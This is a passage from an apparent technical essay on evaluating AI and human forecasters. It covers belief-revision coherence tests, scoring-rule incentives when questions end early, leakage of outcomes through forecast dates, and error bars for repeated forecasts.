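Akke and colleagues found the opposite pattern in models that kept receiving new data. They used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as research agents to search for the best combination of ingredients in chemistry and biology problems. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of experiments and then received the results. Another model read its reasoning and estimated the probability that the first model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

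The researchers collected beliefs from 1,350 such projects and calculated excess movement and the Martingale Score, corrected for noise. Every model overreacted to new results on every dataset. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as in later rounds, when the updates were closer to rational.

Prior knowledge made little difference to how much the models overreacted. The results were similar whether the models saw the real chemical names or the researchers replaced them with unrelated words, such as kinds of cars and trees. Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to a tendency to rely too heavily on data already in the prompt.

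The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. A model could become more attached to its opinion while thinking and still revise it too much when a new result arrives. An AI forecaster alternates between searching for news and reasoning about what it found, so its developer would have to test the two stages separately, by recording a probability before and after each search.

### Comparing a model's revisions with people's

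The coherence tests show whether revisions are predictable, but not whether a given news item justified a given change. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* introduces EvolveCast, a benchmark that uses human forecasters as the standard. It contains 1,613 question-news pairs drawn from 203 yes-no Metaculus questions with at least 100 forecasts each.

The researchers used new comments under each question as signs that something relevant had happened. For each comment, they searched the previous week's news and chose the article most similar to the comment. A model then forecast without the article and again with it. The researchers compared the change in its probability with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast, sorting both into up, down or no meaningful change.

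The models moved in the same direction as the crowd in only 21% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers measured its confidence. Choosing at random among the three options would have matched the crowd a third of the time. Many of the models' changes were also too small. Giving the models all the news up to that date in sequence helped the smallest one slightly but made the two larger ones worse.

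The models did better when the researchers asked them directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it alone. One model went from matching the crowd 34% of the time to about 49%. So the models understood the news better than their numerical forecasts showed.

These are weak results from weak models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from them about the best systems of late 2026. The comparison is also flawed. The models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to record a revision of four percentage points. The crowd's probabilities went through a formula that turns 100% into 73%, so the sizes of the models' and the crowd's changes aren't directly comparable. The crowd's change also covers the whole time since the question opened, while in the main test the model saw a single article.

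A crowd is also an imperfect standard. If it reacts slowly to news, a model that correctly updates at once will seem to overreact. The paper defends the comparison by arguing that the final outcome is a worse standard for judging any single revision. For example, if the evidence supports 60%, a model that jumps to 100% has made a mistake even if the event happens.

### Marking the reasons for a revision

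Another way to judge a revision before settlement is to examine the argument for it. Chai and colleagues reviewed 150 research sessions by leading AI agents on 30 open Polymarket questions. Sessions with process errors, such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without enough support, reached the right answer about as often as sessions without them, so outcomes were a poor guide to the quality of the research.

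They then had a language model grade each stage of a session without knowing the outcome: the searches, the evidence, the reasoning, the probability and the agent's notes. For the probability, it checked whether updates reflected the evidence, and an agent could earn full marks for keeping its forecast when it had found no reason to change it. An agent that invented facts or gave an invalid probability lost all its marks for that stage and received a penalty.

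Training a 35-billion-parameter model on these grades lowered its Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions. With a different training algorithm, the scores were 0.176 and 0.160. The ForecastBench gains suggest that grades given before settlement can be informative about forecasting ability. The Polymarket gains are too small to distinguish from luck, since all the questions came from a single week. Chai and colleagues graded the whole research process, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better revisions.

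### Jumpy weather forecasts

Meteorologists call a series of forecasts jumpy if successive forecasts for the same time differ a lot, especially if they swing back and forth. Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, warn that jumpy forecasts can make users lose confidence in the forecasting system. They examined ECMWF's ensemble forecasts up to two weeks ahead for two large patterns that shape European weather, the North Atlantic Oscillation and the blocking of westerly winds by stationary high pressure.

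Large jumps happened occasionally, and the largest tended to come seven to nine days ahead. A plausible reason is that much earlier forecasts contain little information that could change, while much later ones are already nearly right. The biggest revisions come in between, as the outcome becomes predictable. A rational forecaster would also revise most when its uncertainty was falling fastest.

*Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to storms. It compared ensembles from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US national centre for the 2019 to 2021 seasons, using 139 cases for which all three had at least six consecutive forecasts, issued 12 hours apart.

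Their index separates steady revision from flip-flopping. It is the average size of the changes between successive forecasts, minus the size of the first-to-last change divided by the number of revisions. With single numbers instead of ensembles, the path 50, 80, 60, 100 has an average change of 30 points. Its first-to-last change is 50 points over three revisions, or 16.7 each, so its index is 13.3. The path 50, 70, 90, 100 also rises 50 points overall but never turns back, so its index is zero.

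Hurricane Laura in August 2020 was an extreme case. For two days, successive ECMWF ensembles alternated between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall, while the other two ensembles did not alternate. Across all the storms, the jumpiest cases for one centre were usually unremarkable for the others, which suggests that the jumps came from the models or chance rather than the weather.

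On average, the predicted position for a given moment shifted sideways by 80 to 90 kilometres between the forecast made five days ahead and the next one, 12 hours later. The ECMWF ensemble's typical sideways error at five days was about 175 kilometres. A user who knows these figures can weigh acting now against waiting for the next forecast.

The study also contains an indirect check on whether the jumps were justified. For each centre, the average size of the jumps roughly matched the average improvement in the error score from one forecast to the next. A rational forecaster would show this match, for the same reason that movement should match the reduction in uncertainty. The match was closest for ECMWF, whose jumps, despite Laura, were on average about as large as its new information warranted.

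Stability was a poor guide to accuracy in individual cases. For ECMWF forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, the correlation with error was only 0.18 to 0.29 for the size of a jump, compared with 0.45 to 0.67 for the ensemble's spread. Sequences with more total change did have larger average errors, probably because a forecast that starts far from the truth has to change more to reach it. But flip-flopping itself didn't go with larger errors. Richardson and colleagues therefore advise users not to treat agreement between successive forecasts as a sign of confidence.

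### What stability costs

Users have good reasons to want stable forecasts. Pappenberger and Cloke (2011), in *On forecast (in)consistency in a hydro-meteorological chain*, describe the difficulty flood services face when one forecast calls for a warning and the next one doesn't. Reversing a warning is expensive, and people may ignore the next one. But a forecast that never changes can't pass on new information, so the question in their subtitle, whether inconsistency is a "curse or blessing", has no simple answer.

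The National Hurricane Center publishes a measure of consistency alongside its forecast errors. Cangialosi and colleagues compare how much the official track forecasts and the models' forecasts changed from one six-hour cycle to the next, at lead times of around 96 and 120 hours. In the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the official forecasts had lower errors than the models and were notably more consistent. They argue that consistency gives users a more reliable basis for planning.

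Forecasters can achieve low error and high consistency in two ways. They can combine many models, which cancels out random differences and makes forecasts steadier and more accurate. Or they can move only part of the way towards new guidance, so that they won't have to move back if the guidance changes again. Richardson and colleagues describe this as a balance that hurricane forecasters have to strike. Low error and high consistency don't show which method forecasters used, but Nordhaus's test could. If they were holding back, their revisions would tend to continue in the same direction.

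If a grader rewards stability directly, forecasters score best by moving only part of the way when news arrives. Suppose the grader adds half the squared size of each revision to the Brier score as a penalty. A forecaster is at 40% when news arrives that supports 70%. If it optimizes its expected score one day at a time, it will report 60%, then 67% the next day and 69% the day after, even with no further news. These are the slow, predictable revisions that coherence tests are meant to detect, and on each of those days readers get a worse forecast than if it had moved straight to 70%.

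A better solution is for the people who use the forecast to keep their own decisions stable. Suppose a town orders an evacuation when the risk rises above 50%, and successive forecasts are 45%, 52%, 47% and 55%. If the town cancels the order whenever the risk falls below 50%, it will issue the order, cancel it and issue it again. If it cancels only below 30%, it will issue the order once and keep it in place. The forecaster can report its actual estimate under either rule.

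Developers can still remove jumps that carry no information. The US ensemble was the jumpiest of the three until a 2020 upgrade, which improved its spread and raised its size from 21 forecasts to 31, brought it into line with the others. Developers can do the equivalent for a language model by averaging several runs. If a single answer has a standard deviation of five points, the average of ten independent runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6, which reduces the movement due to noise by 90%.

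### What a coherence test can't measure

Suppose a forecaster says 50% on every question until the outcome is known. Its revisions before settlement are all zero, so they have no predictable direction. At settlement it moves to 0% or 100%, and its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both 0.25. It therefore passes the movement test on every question, even though its forecasts gave no information.

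A forecaster that always says 50% passes the test even if it is badly calibrated. If only 20% of the events happen, the right constant forecast is 20%, but the movement from 50% to either outcome is still 0.25, the same as the initial uncertainty. The test does catch other constant forecasts that are badly calibrated. A forecaster that always says 20% about events that happen half the time has an average movement of 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, more than twice its initial uncertainty of 0.16.

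Coherence therefore can't replace a proper score. Akke et al. make the same point about research agents, which can satisfy the martingale property and still choose poor experiments, or violate it and do well. This matters particularly for training. He et al. suggest using their score as a training objective, but a model trained on it alone could learn to stop revising, so a developer would have to train it on accuracy as well.

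Forecasters with similar accuracy can still revise very differently. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained models of 19 designs on 11 datasets, including electricity demand, petrol sales and exchange rates. For each dataset, they kept the models whose error was within 5% of the best. They then compared the paths of these models' forecasts for successive moments, of their successive forecasts for the same moment, and of their errors.

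On average, the two most different models at a given time moved in opposite directions on 84% of steps. Those two were the extremes of a group that often had more than 100 models, and 84% is the highest of the results for the three kinds of path, so it doesn't describe revisions alone. But even the most divergent fixed pair of models disagreed about direction on 57% of steps, close to the 50% expected by chance. The gap between two models' individual predictions gave little indication of whether they moved in the same direction.

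In one example, 75 of 173 nearly equally accurate models predicted that the price of Bitcoin would rise over the following week, and 98 predicted that it would fall. Albini and colleagues studied forecasts of quantities and left probability forecasts to later work, so it isn't yet known how much equally accurate AI forecasters of events differ in their revisions.

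## Questions that can end early

A hurricane forecast issued at noon on Monday for noon on Wednesday has a lead time of 48 hours whatever the storm does. But the question "Will the minister resign by 31 December?" settles as yes on the day the minister resigns and can settle as no only at the end of the year, so how long it stays open depends on the answer. This is a problem for graders who sort forecasts by lead time, because they need an end date to count back from, and for graders who average over time, because they need a duration to divide by.

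### How an early end rewards exaggeration

A time-averaged score is proper if the grader fixes the weights in advance. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the score stops being proper when the grader divides by the time the question was actually open.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of week 2. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves as no after 52 weeks. A forecaster gives some probability p for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened, 0% for the other 50.

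If the event happens, the question has lasted only two weeks, so p stood for its whole life and the Brier score is (1 − p)². If the event doesn't happen, p stood for two weeks out of 52, and the score is (2/52)p². The forecaster therefore expects

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The expected score is lowest at p = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%. A forecaster who honestly says 10% expects a score of 0.081, but saying 74% would lower the expected score to 0.026.

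In general, if the true probability is t and the possible early end comes after a share i of the question's scheduled life, the best report is

t ÷ (t + (1 − t)i)

The exaggeration grows as i shrinks. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, i is 1/730 and the best report is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% for this case because they use 1 instead of 0.01 as the true probability. They also conclude that forecasters on a site that accepts only whole percentages would round up to 100%, but with the right formula that would happen only if the question lasted more than 50 years. An incentive to report 88% for a 1% risk is still a serious problem, and they point out that it would have applied to a question about nuclear war asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis.

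The 74% is also the correct probability for someone who picks a random moment from the time the question was open and finds that it falls in the first two weeks. The moment is certain to fall there if the event happened and has only a 2/52 chance if it didn't, so finding it there raises the probability of the event from 10% to 74%. Averaging over the time a question was open amounts to picking such a moment. The forecaster on the day doesn't have this evidence, because they don't know how long the question will stay open.

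Few real events have a single decisive date. The event in the earlier example has a 40% chance of happening within 100 days, spread evenly over the days. For that event, the table compares the honest forecast with the one that scores best when the grader averages scores over the days the question was open.

| Days elapsed without the event | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|
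| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 50 | 23% | 29% |
| 90 | 5% | 5% |

The incentive is strongest at the start, when a warning would be most useful, and almost vanishes by the end.

### Did forecasters respond to the incentive?

Sempere and Lawsen looked at a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They found the crowd's early forecasts far too high, which is the error the scoring rule encourages. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, and a rule of thumb based only on that record gives about a 7% chance of his leaving within the next 182. But the crowd may have thought he was in danger of losing office, and one question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone exaggerated on purpose. They suggest that people learn from their scores, and that those who happen to exaggerate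 rise in the rankings.

The flaw could also explain some of the benefit of "extremizing", or pushing the crowd's probability towards 0% or 100%, which helped the Good Judgment Project win the US intelligence community's tournament. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards. Raising the forecast from 60% to 75% improves the expected score from 0.168 to 0.150 when the grader divides by the time open, but worsens it from 0.24 to 0.2625 under a proper score. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was small, and the project's margin of victory supports them, since its best forecasters were reportedly 35% to 72% more accurate than any rival team.

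Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem and had raised it with the tournament's organisers, but that the other participants had voted against a correction. The company added that its professional forecasters use a private platform with a proper scoring rule.

It isn't clear whether the public site, Good Judgment Open, has changed its rule since 2021. Its explanation of its scores describes the improper version, an average over every day on which a person had an active forecast. There is more evidence about CSET-Foretell, another site the paper criticised, which ran on software from the same company, Cultivate Labs. CSET-Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. The initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes Brier scores and scores relative to the crowd, and mentions no adjustment for early endings.

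One result suggests that the RAND Forecasting Initiative site was still using the improper rule. A list of scores on the site includes a question on whether the United States would strike Iran before 1 August 2025. The question ended on 21 June, 40 days early, with a score 1.646 worse than the crowd's. The largest possible gap is 2, on Brier's original scale. If the site had counted the last 40 days as zeros, a gap of 1.646 would have been possible only if the question had opened at least six months before the strike, which seems unlikely for a question with an August deadline.

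### Zeros after settlement

The remedy is to divide by the scheduled length of the question, whatever happens. In the 52-week example, the two weeks then count for 2/52 whether or not the event happens, and the expected score becomes

(2/52) × [0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p²]

The part in brackets is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is lowest for a forecast of 10%. Forecasting 74% now gives an expected score of 0.019, more than five times the 0.0035 for forecasting 10%.

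The same reasoning covers any number of revisions. Suppose a question is scheduled to last N days. The forecast for day k adds its score divided by N if the question is still open, and nothing if it has settled. Its expected contribution is

(1/N) × (chance the question is still open on day k) × (expected score if it is)

The forecaster can influence only the last factor, and a proper score makes honesty the best policy there.

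Metaculus has long done this. Its *New scoring system* (2016) announced that the new scores would fix "a concern with how early resolutions are treated", and in its guidance on closing questions, Metaculus says the adjustment is necessary to stop people gaming the points. It gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Because the question can settle early only as yes, a forecaster could otherwise start near 100% and lower the number later. Metaculus calls its method "score truncation", but Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice, reducing the divisor to the time the question was open.

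This method can give accurate forecasters small scores when a question ends early. Someone who forecasts 90% from the first day of a 100-day question has a baseline score of +85 while the question is open. If the event happens on day 10, the final score is only +8.5. This surprises new users so often that Metaculus answers the question "Why did I get a small score when I was right?" in its help pages.

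If the weeks after a question ends are scored as zero, a forecaster's average Brier score can look too good, because zero is the score for a perfect forecast. Suppose a 52-week question ends after two weeks because the event happens. A forecaster who said 0% for both weeks gets 2/52, or 0.038. Graders should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or against a baseline that receives the same zeros, rather than treat the raw score as a measure of accuracy.

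To get a more readable score, a grader can add up the daily scores from many questions and divide by the total time the questions were open. The outcomes still affect that total slightly, but this hardly changes the best report. If the other questions were open for 5,000 weeks in total, the question in the example adds either two weeks or 52, and the best report is 10.1%.

### When the outcome sets the weights

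Early endings are one case of a more general problem. Suppose a forecast counts with weight a if the event happens and weight b if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the best report is

ta ÷ (ta + (1 − t)b)

which equals t only if a and b are the same (leaving aside events that are certain or impossible). It would be natural, for example, to want forecasts of nuclear war to count ten times as much if war breaks out. But a forecaster who believes the chance is 1% would then do best to say 9%.

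Philosophers have discussed whether a person can coherently care more about being accurate in some possible worlds than in others. Levinstein claims that no strictly proper score of the usual kind allows this. Janda (2023) argues in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance* that the difficulty can be overcome. A platform can't overcome it just by multiplying its scores by a weight that depends on the outcome.

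Weights that change over time can make the problem better or worse. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that late errors should count more because forecasting gets easier as information accumulates. Using data from 498 tournament questions, they recommend a Brier score whose weights rise linearly over time, and they prove that their scores are strictly proper. For questions that can end early, such a guarantee depends on whether the weights rise towards the scheduled end or the actual end. The next table applies several weekly weightings to the 52-week example.

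| Weights | Best report when the evidence supports 10% |
|---|---|
| Rising towards the actual end | 98% |
| Equal over the time actually open | 74% |
| Falling towards the actual end | 60% |
| Any of these over all 52 weeks, with zeros after settlement | 10% |

The Trajectory Proper Score of Raghu and colleagues uses falling weights by default. They set the weights from the number of steps each task actually took, although their theorem requires weights fixed in advance. They say the theorem should then be read as applying separately to tasks of each length. But the agent doesn't know the length on the first step, so its honest probability at that point may differ from the honest probability for tasks of that length.

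Suppose successful tasks take ten steps and failures run to a limit of 30. The first forecast then has a weight of 2/11 in a success and 2/31 in a failure. An agent with a 40% chance of success gets its best expected score by giving 65% as its first forecast. The online-shop experiment had a similar pattern, since unfinished attempts counted as failures and were much longer than finished ones.

The researchers' main experimental result was that recalibrating an agent's stated confidence changed the path score greatly and a ranking measure hardly at all. The weighting probably doesn't explain this, since they gave both versions the same weights. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the scores, as computed, reward honesty. Setting the weights over the full 30 steps, with zeros once a task finishes, would restore the guarantee.

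A leaderboard that scores only the questions settled so far is the extreme case of this problem. Halfway through the year, every "by 31 December" question that has settled has settled as yes. The noes have zero weight, so the best report on every question is 100%. Someone who gave 30% to each event has a Brier score of 0.49 on the settled questions, while someone who gave 90% to everything has 0.01. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading CSET-Foretell forecaster who noticed this incentive on a question about an antitrust suit against a technology company. The forecaster wrote that a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no could come only in about five years, when they would probably no longer care about the points.

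### Sorting forecasts by days before settlement

Weather services sort forecasts by lead time. Doing the same for questions that can end early, by counting back from settlement, gives misleading results even if the forecaster is perfect.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each day and the question has 51 days left. An honest forecaster says 40%, since 1 − 0.99⁵¹ = 0.40. If the event happens the next day, the grader files the forecast under "one day before settlement", where 40% looks far too low, even though nobody could have known that the event was a day away.

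The calibration chart for that group would be misleading. A question with 51 days left can settle the next day only if the event happens, so the event happens after every 40% forecast in the group, and the grader would conclude that the forecaster should have said 100%. Among all 40% forecasts made with 51 days left until the scheduled close, the event happens 40% of the time, as it should.

When questions can end early, the average score one day before settlement is misleading. For example, if many 100-day questions cover events with the same 1% daily chance, the honest forecast on the opening day is 63%, with an expected Brier score of 0.232. One day before settlement, the same forecaster's average score is 0.230, so it seems not to have improved, although it correctly lowered its forecast every day. If the grader instead scores the questions still open one day before their scheduled close,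 the honest forecast is 1% and the expected score is 0.01.

When a question has a set date, as "Who will win the election?" does, counting back from settlement is harmless because the date is the same whoever wins.

### Forecast dates that give away the answer

Researchers who test AI systems on past questions have to choose the dates on which each system pretends to be forecasting. If they place these dates at fixed fractions of each question's life, such as a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from opening to settlement, every question supplies the same number of forecasts, but the system can infer something about the outcome from the date. For example, if a 100-day question has its halfway forecast on day 15, it must have settled on day 30, and an early settlement means yes.

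Even a single forecast date can hint at the outcome, without the system seeing the whole schedule. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening on day 10 of a 100-day question and otherwise never happens. The question settles on day 10 if the event happens and on day 100 if it doesn't, and the researcher picks a random date between opening and settlement. If that date falls in the first ten days, the chance of the event is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%. A model trained on many questions with dates chosen this way could learn the pattern without any researcher noticing, and would then do worse on live questions, where the date carries no such hint.

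*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) spaces five forecast dates between a question's opening and its scheduled close, with gaps that grow over time. On a 100-day question, they fall roughly on days 3, 6, 16, 39 and 99. The paper doesn't use the settlement date to choose them because that date is correlated with the answer and "would leak information". It then drops any date after settlement, which leaves 86% of the dates on average.

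This schedule gives the system no information it couldn't have had on the day. But the averaging introduces a bias, because the study averages the remaining scores for each question before averaging across questions. If an event happens on day 10, the first two forecasts make up the whole score for that question, but if it never happens they make up only two-fifths. With a 10% chance of the event on day 10 and none afterwards, an early forecast of 22% gets the best expected score. The study compares its system with the human crowd on the same dates, so the bias affects both, but it still favours whichever gave higher early probabilities to events that could end a question early. Dividing each question's total score by five, even when it ends early, would remove the bias.

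*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) tests whether AI systems can predict the outcome of company takeovers, and it chooses forecast dates in two ways. If the companies gave an expected closing date, it picks dates between the announcement and that date, which any investor would know at the time. If they gave no date, it takes a forecast every two months until the deal actually closes. The second method is safe if the two-month steps start from the announcement, because each forecast date then reveals only that the deal is still pending, which is public knowledge. If the steps ran backwards from the actual close, the dates would reveal when the deal was going to end.

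Forecasters can legitimately use a question's scheduled closing date. A participant in *The Autocast Competition*, a contest for AI forecasters, complained that many questions amounted to looking up, a day or two before the end, whether something had already happened. The organisers replied that the time left until the closing date was a useful feature for some true-or-false questions but not decisive for most. People use the same information when they lower a forecast as a deadline approaches. The closing date would be a leak only if the data gave the day the question actually ended.

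### Which lead times a grader can use

A lead time is legitimate if the forecaster could have worked it out when it made the forecast. For a question with a deadline, the time left until the scheduled close qualifies. The time since the question opened also qualifies. The time left until settlement qualifies only when the settlement date doesn't depend on the answer.

Sorting by time to the scheduled close also has a drawback, because questions drop out as they settle. Of 100 questions about events with a 1% daily chance, about 40 are still open after 90 days. A grader can fairly compare two forecasters on those 40, but part of any improvement in the average score since the opening day comes from the change in questions. Also, "30 days to the close" doesn't mean 30 days before the event, which might happen tomorrow.

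Another solution is to ask about a period that moves with the forecast, such as the next 30 days. Storm-formation outlooks do this, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Iran would attack US forces "in the next six months", scoring each month's forecasts as a separate batch. Every forecast then covers the same length of time, and the grader can count each one once, no matter when the event happens. The grader has to wait until a forecast's full period has passed before including it in an average, even if the event happens on the first day. Otherwise, the average will again include early yeses before the noes from the same period are known.

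Counting back from the event is still the right way to measure how much warning a forecaster gave, as long as the grader also counts the forecaster's false alarms.

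## How much evidence repeated forecasts give

An AI system that updates its forecasts on 50 questions every hour for 100 days issues 120,000 forecasts. The test is less demanding than that number suggests, because the system has faced only 50 outcomes. A surprise on one question can make up to 2,400 forecasts wrong at once.

### Five thousand forecasts worth about 55

Suppose the system updates once a day, for a total of 5,000 forecasts. A system that forecasts 20% on a question for 100 days gets the same Brier score every day, 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. A grader learns as much from one of those scores as from all 100. Real forecasters revise, so their daily scores on a question vary, but the scores are still highly correlated because they depend on the same outcome.

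Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of each household. They measure it with the **design effect**, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. If each question has m forecasts, and any two scores on the same question have correlation r, then

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The formula comes from adding up the variances and covariances of the scores. If each score has variance v, the variance of the sum of m scores includes m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing the total by m² gives a variance of (v/m)(1 + (m − 1)r) for the average, compared with v/m for independent scores.

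With 100 forecasts per question and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1. The 5,000 forecasts therefore carry as much information as about 55 independent ones (5,000 ÷ 90.1).

| Questions | Forecasts per question | Correlation | Total forecasts | Equivalent independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 55 |
| 50 | 2,400 | 0.9 | 120,000 | 56 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 99 |
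| 200 | 100 | 0.9 | 20,000 | 222 |

Switching from daily to hourly updates adds almost no evidence, because the equivalent number of independent scores can never exceed the number of questions divided by the correlation between scores on the same question. Adding questions increases the equivalent number in proportion. The formula is a simplification, since scores from neighbouring days are usually more alike than scores from months apart.

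Rare events reduce the evidence further. If each of the 50 events has a 2% chance, only about one will happen, and the test of whether the system can predict such events rests on that one case. Similarly, the full title of *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) gives the sample size for extreme values as the number of "exceedances", the times an outcome passes the extreme threshold.

### Error bars and rankings

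Suppose two systems forecast the same 50 questions every day for 100 days. The daily difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, and differences on the same question have a correlation of 0.9 across days. A grader who treats the 5,000 differences as independent gets a standard error of 0.002 for the average difference, when the correct figure is 0.020. If the systems are equally good, this grader will find a statistically significant difference 84% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

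If one system is truly better by 0.02, the worse one will still score better in about one test in six. A grader would need about 400 such questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

When comparing two systems, the correlation that matters is between their score differences on different days, which can be lower than the correlation between their scores. If the two forecasts cross back and forth by chance, extra updates help average out the noise in the differences. If one system consistently gives a higher probability than the other, the outcome decides which one scores better on nearly every day of the question, so extra updates help less.

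Beuoy interprets a model's share of the money in his betting contest as the probability that it is the correct model. In his basketball playoff contest, that probability was based on thousands of plays but only 84 outcomes.

Frequent updating does make tests of the revisions more informative. A rational forecaster's successive revisions are uncorrelated, so 50 questions with 100 revisions each provide nearly 5,000 observations on whether one revision predicts the next. Thousands of updates can therefore show that a system reacts too slowly, but still leave it unclear whether the system is accurate.

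### Resampling, overlapping forecasts and elections

A simple remedy is to reduce each question to one number, such as its time-averaged score, and calculate the standard error from those 50 numbers. Another is the bootstrap, in which the grader draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and keeps every forecast for each question drawn. The grader does this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting average score differences gives an error bar, and the share of samples in which each system comes first shows how secure the ranking is. With very few questions, the bootstrap error bar is too narrow, by nearly a fifth when there are ten.

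Forecasts of different outcomes can still cover overlapping periods. Suppose a system forecasts every day the chance of a major earthquake in a region within the next seven days. Forecasts made three days apart have four days in common. If the correlation between two scores equals the share of days their forecasts have in common, the design effect for a long series is 1 + 2 × (6/7 + 5/7 + … + 1/7) = 7, so a year of daily forecasts gives about as much evidence as 52 independent ones.

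The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for such series in 1995. It divides the average score difference by a standard error that accounts for the correlations between nearby forecasts. A correction that David Harvey and colleagues published in 1997 makes the test more conservative for short series. With 30 daily forecasts made a week ahead, it shrinks the test statistic by 22%. The test assumes that the score differences behave in a stable way over time. It also needs new outcomes to keep arriving, so it doesn't work for 100 forecasts of one election, whose scores stay correlated however far apart the forecasts are made.

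Separate questions can also depend on one event. Suppose 20 of the 50 questions ask who will win various races in the same election, and a polling error gives the scores on any two of them a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the total score is then 30 + 20 + 20 × 19 × 0.5 = 240 times that of one question, instead of the 50 times it would be if all the questions were independent. The 50 questions together give as much evidence as 50² ÷ 240, or about ten, independent ones, which is less than the 30 unrelated questions would give on their own.

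The grader can recover most of the loss by averaging the 20 election questions into one result before averaging across topics, which brings the equivalent number to about 31. This also gives the election much less weight, which may not suit someone who mainly cares about elections. When resampling, the grader should draw all 20 election questions together. Grouping questions takes judgement, because a war can affect questions about oil prices, shipping and elections at once. The grader should therefore choose the groups before seeing any scores.

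### Testing win probabilities in basketball

Sports broadcasters publish win probabilities that change with almost every play, which gives statisticians many series of revised forecasts with known outcomes. Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020), in *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*, examined the win probabilities that the sports network ESPN published for the 2018–19 season. They had 396,991 forecasts from 1,213 games, and they used the number of games as the sample size.

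Their method has two parts. At each point in the game, such as half-time, they average the difference in Brier score between two forecasters over all the games and put an error bar around it. The true chance of a home win is unknown, so they use the largest variance it could produce. With the Brier score, the error bar then has a simple form:

Average difference ± 1.96 × (typical gap between the two forecasts) ÷ √(number of games)

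The typical gap is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. If two AI systems typically differed by ten percentage points on 50 questions, the error bar would be ±0.028. This covers luck in how those questions turned out, but not the chance that a different set of questions would have suited one system better. Resampling whole questions covers both.

The second part combines all moments into one test. Yeh and colleagues square the average difference at each moment and add up the squares over the whole game. They use the correlations between moments to calculate how large the total would usually be if the forecasters were equally good throughout. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so the test can show that two forecasters differ at some stage, but not that one is better overall. It could find a difference when one forecaster is better early and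 worse late, even if the two are equally good overall.

ESPN's model significantly outperformed four simple models, including one that used only the current score. It did not significantly outperform a simple logistic regression that used the score and the teams' relative strength, either at any single moment or over the whole game. The regression scored slightly better until the final moments. Because the regression measured relative strength with ESPN's own pre-game probability, the comparison is mainly about how the two models updated during the game.

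In simulations with equally good forecasters, the test wrongly found a difference 3% to 5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When one model used both the score and the teams' strength and the other used only the score, the test detected the difference 38% of the time with 100 games, 75% with 250 and 98% with 500. A benchmark with 100 questions could easily miss a similar gap between two AI systems.

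To use the method on news questions, a grader could measure time as a share of each question's scheduled duration and count the difference as zero after the question settles. But Yeh and colleagues' theory assumes that games come one after another, whereas many news questions are open at once and are affected by the same events.

### Comparing forecasters while results come in

People check leaderboards repeatedly, but an ordinary 95% error bar is valid only for one look at a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who looks ten times at equal intervals has about a 19% chance of seeing a false difference at least once. Choe and Ramdas solve this with a **confidence sequence**, a series of error bars, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average difference.

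The method works like a bet. Suppose someone claims that system A has been no better than system B on average. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets on A in each round, on terms that would not be profitable if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the chance that the sceptic's money reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting lasts. The grader can therefore reject the claim as soon as the money reaches $20. A confidence sequence applies this test to every possible size of the difference, in both directions, and keeps the sizes it has not rejected. The scores must have a fixed range, as Brier scores do, but the method makes no assumptions about how events or forecasts arise.

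This flexibility reduces precision. Choe and Ramdas also describe an approximate version for large samples, which can be tuned to be narrowest at a chosen sample size. Even at that size, it is about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary error bar, so it needs about 2.4 times as many outcomes for the same precision.

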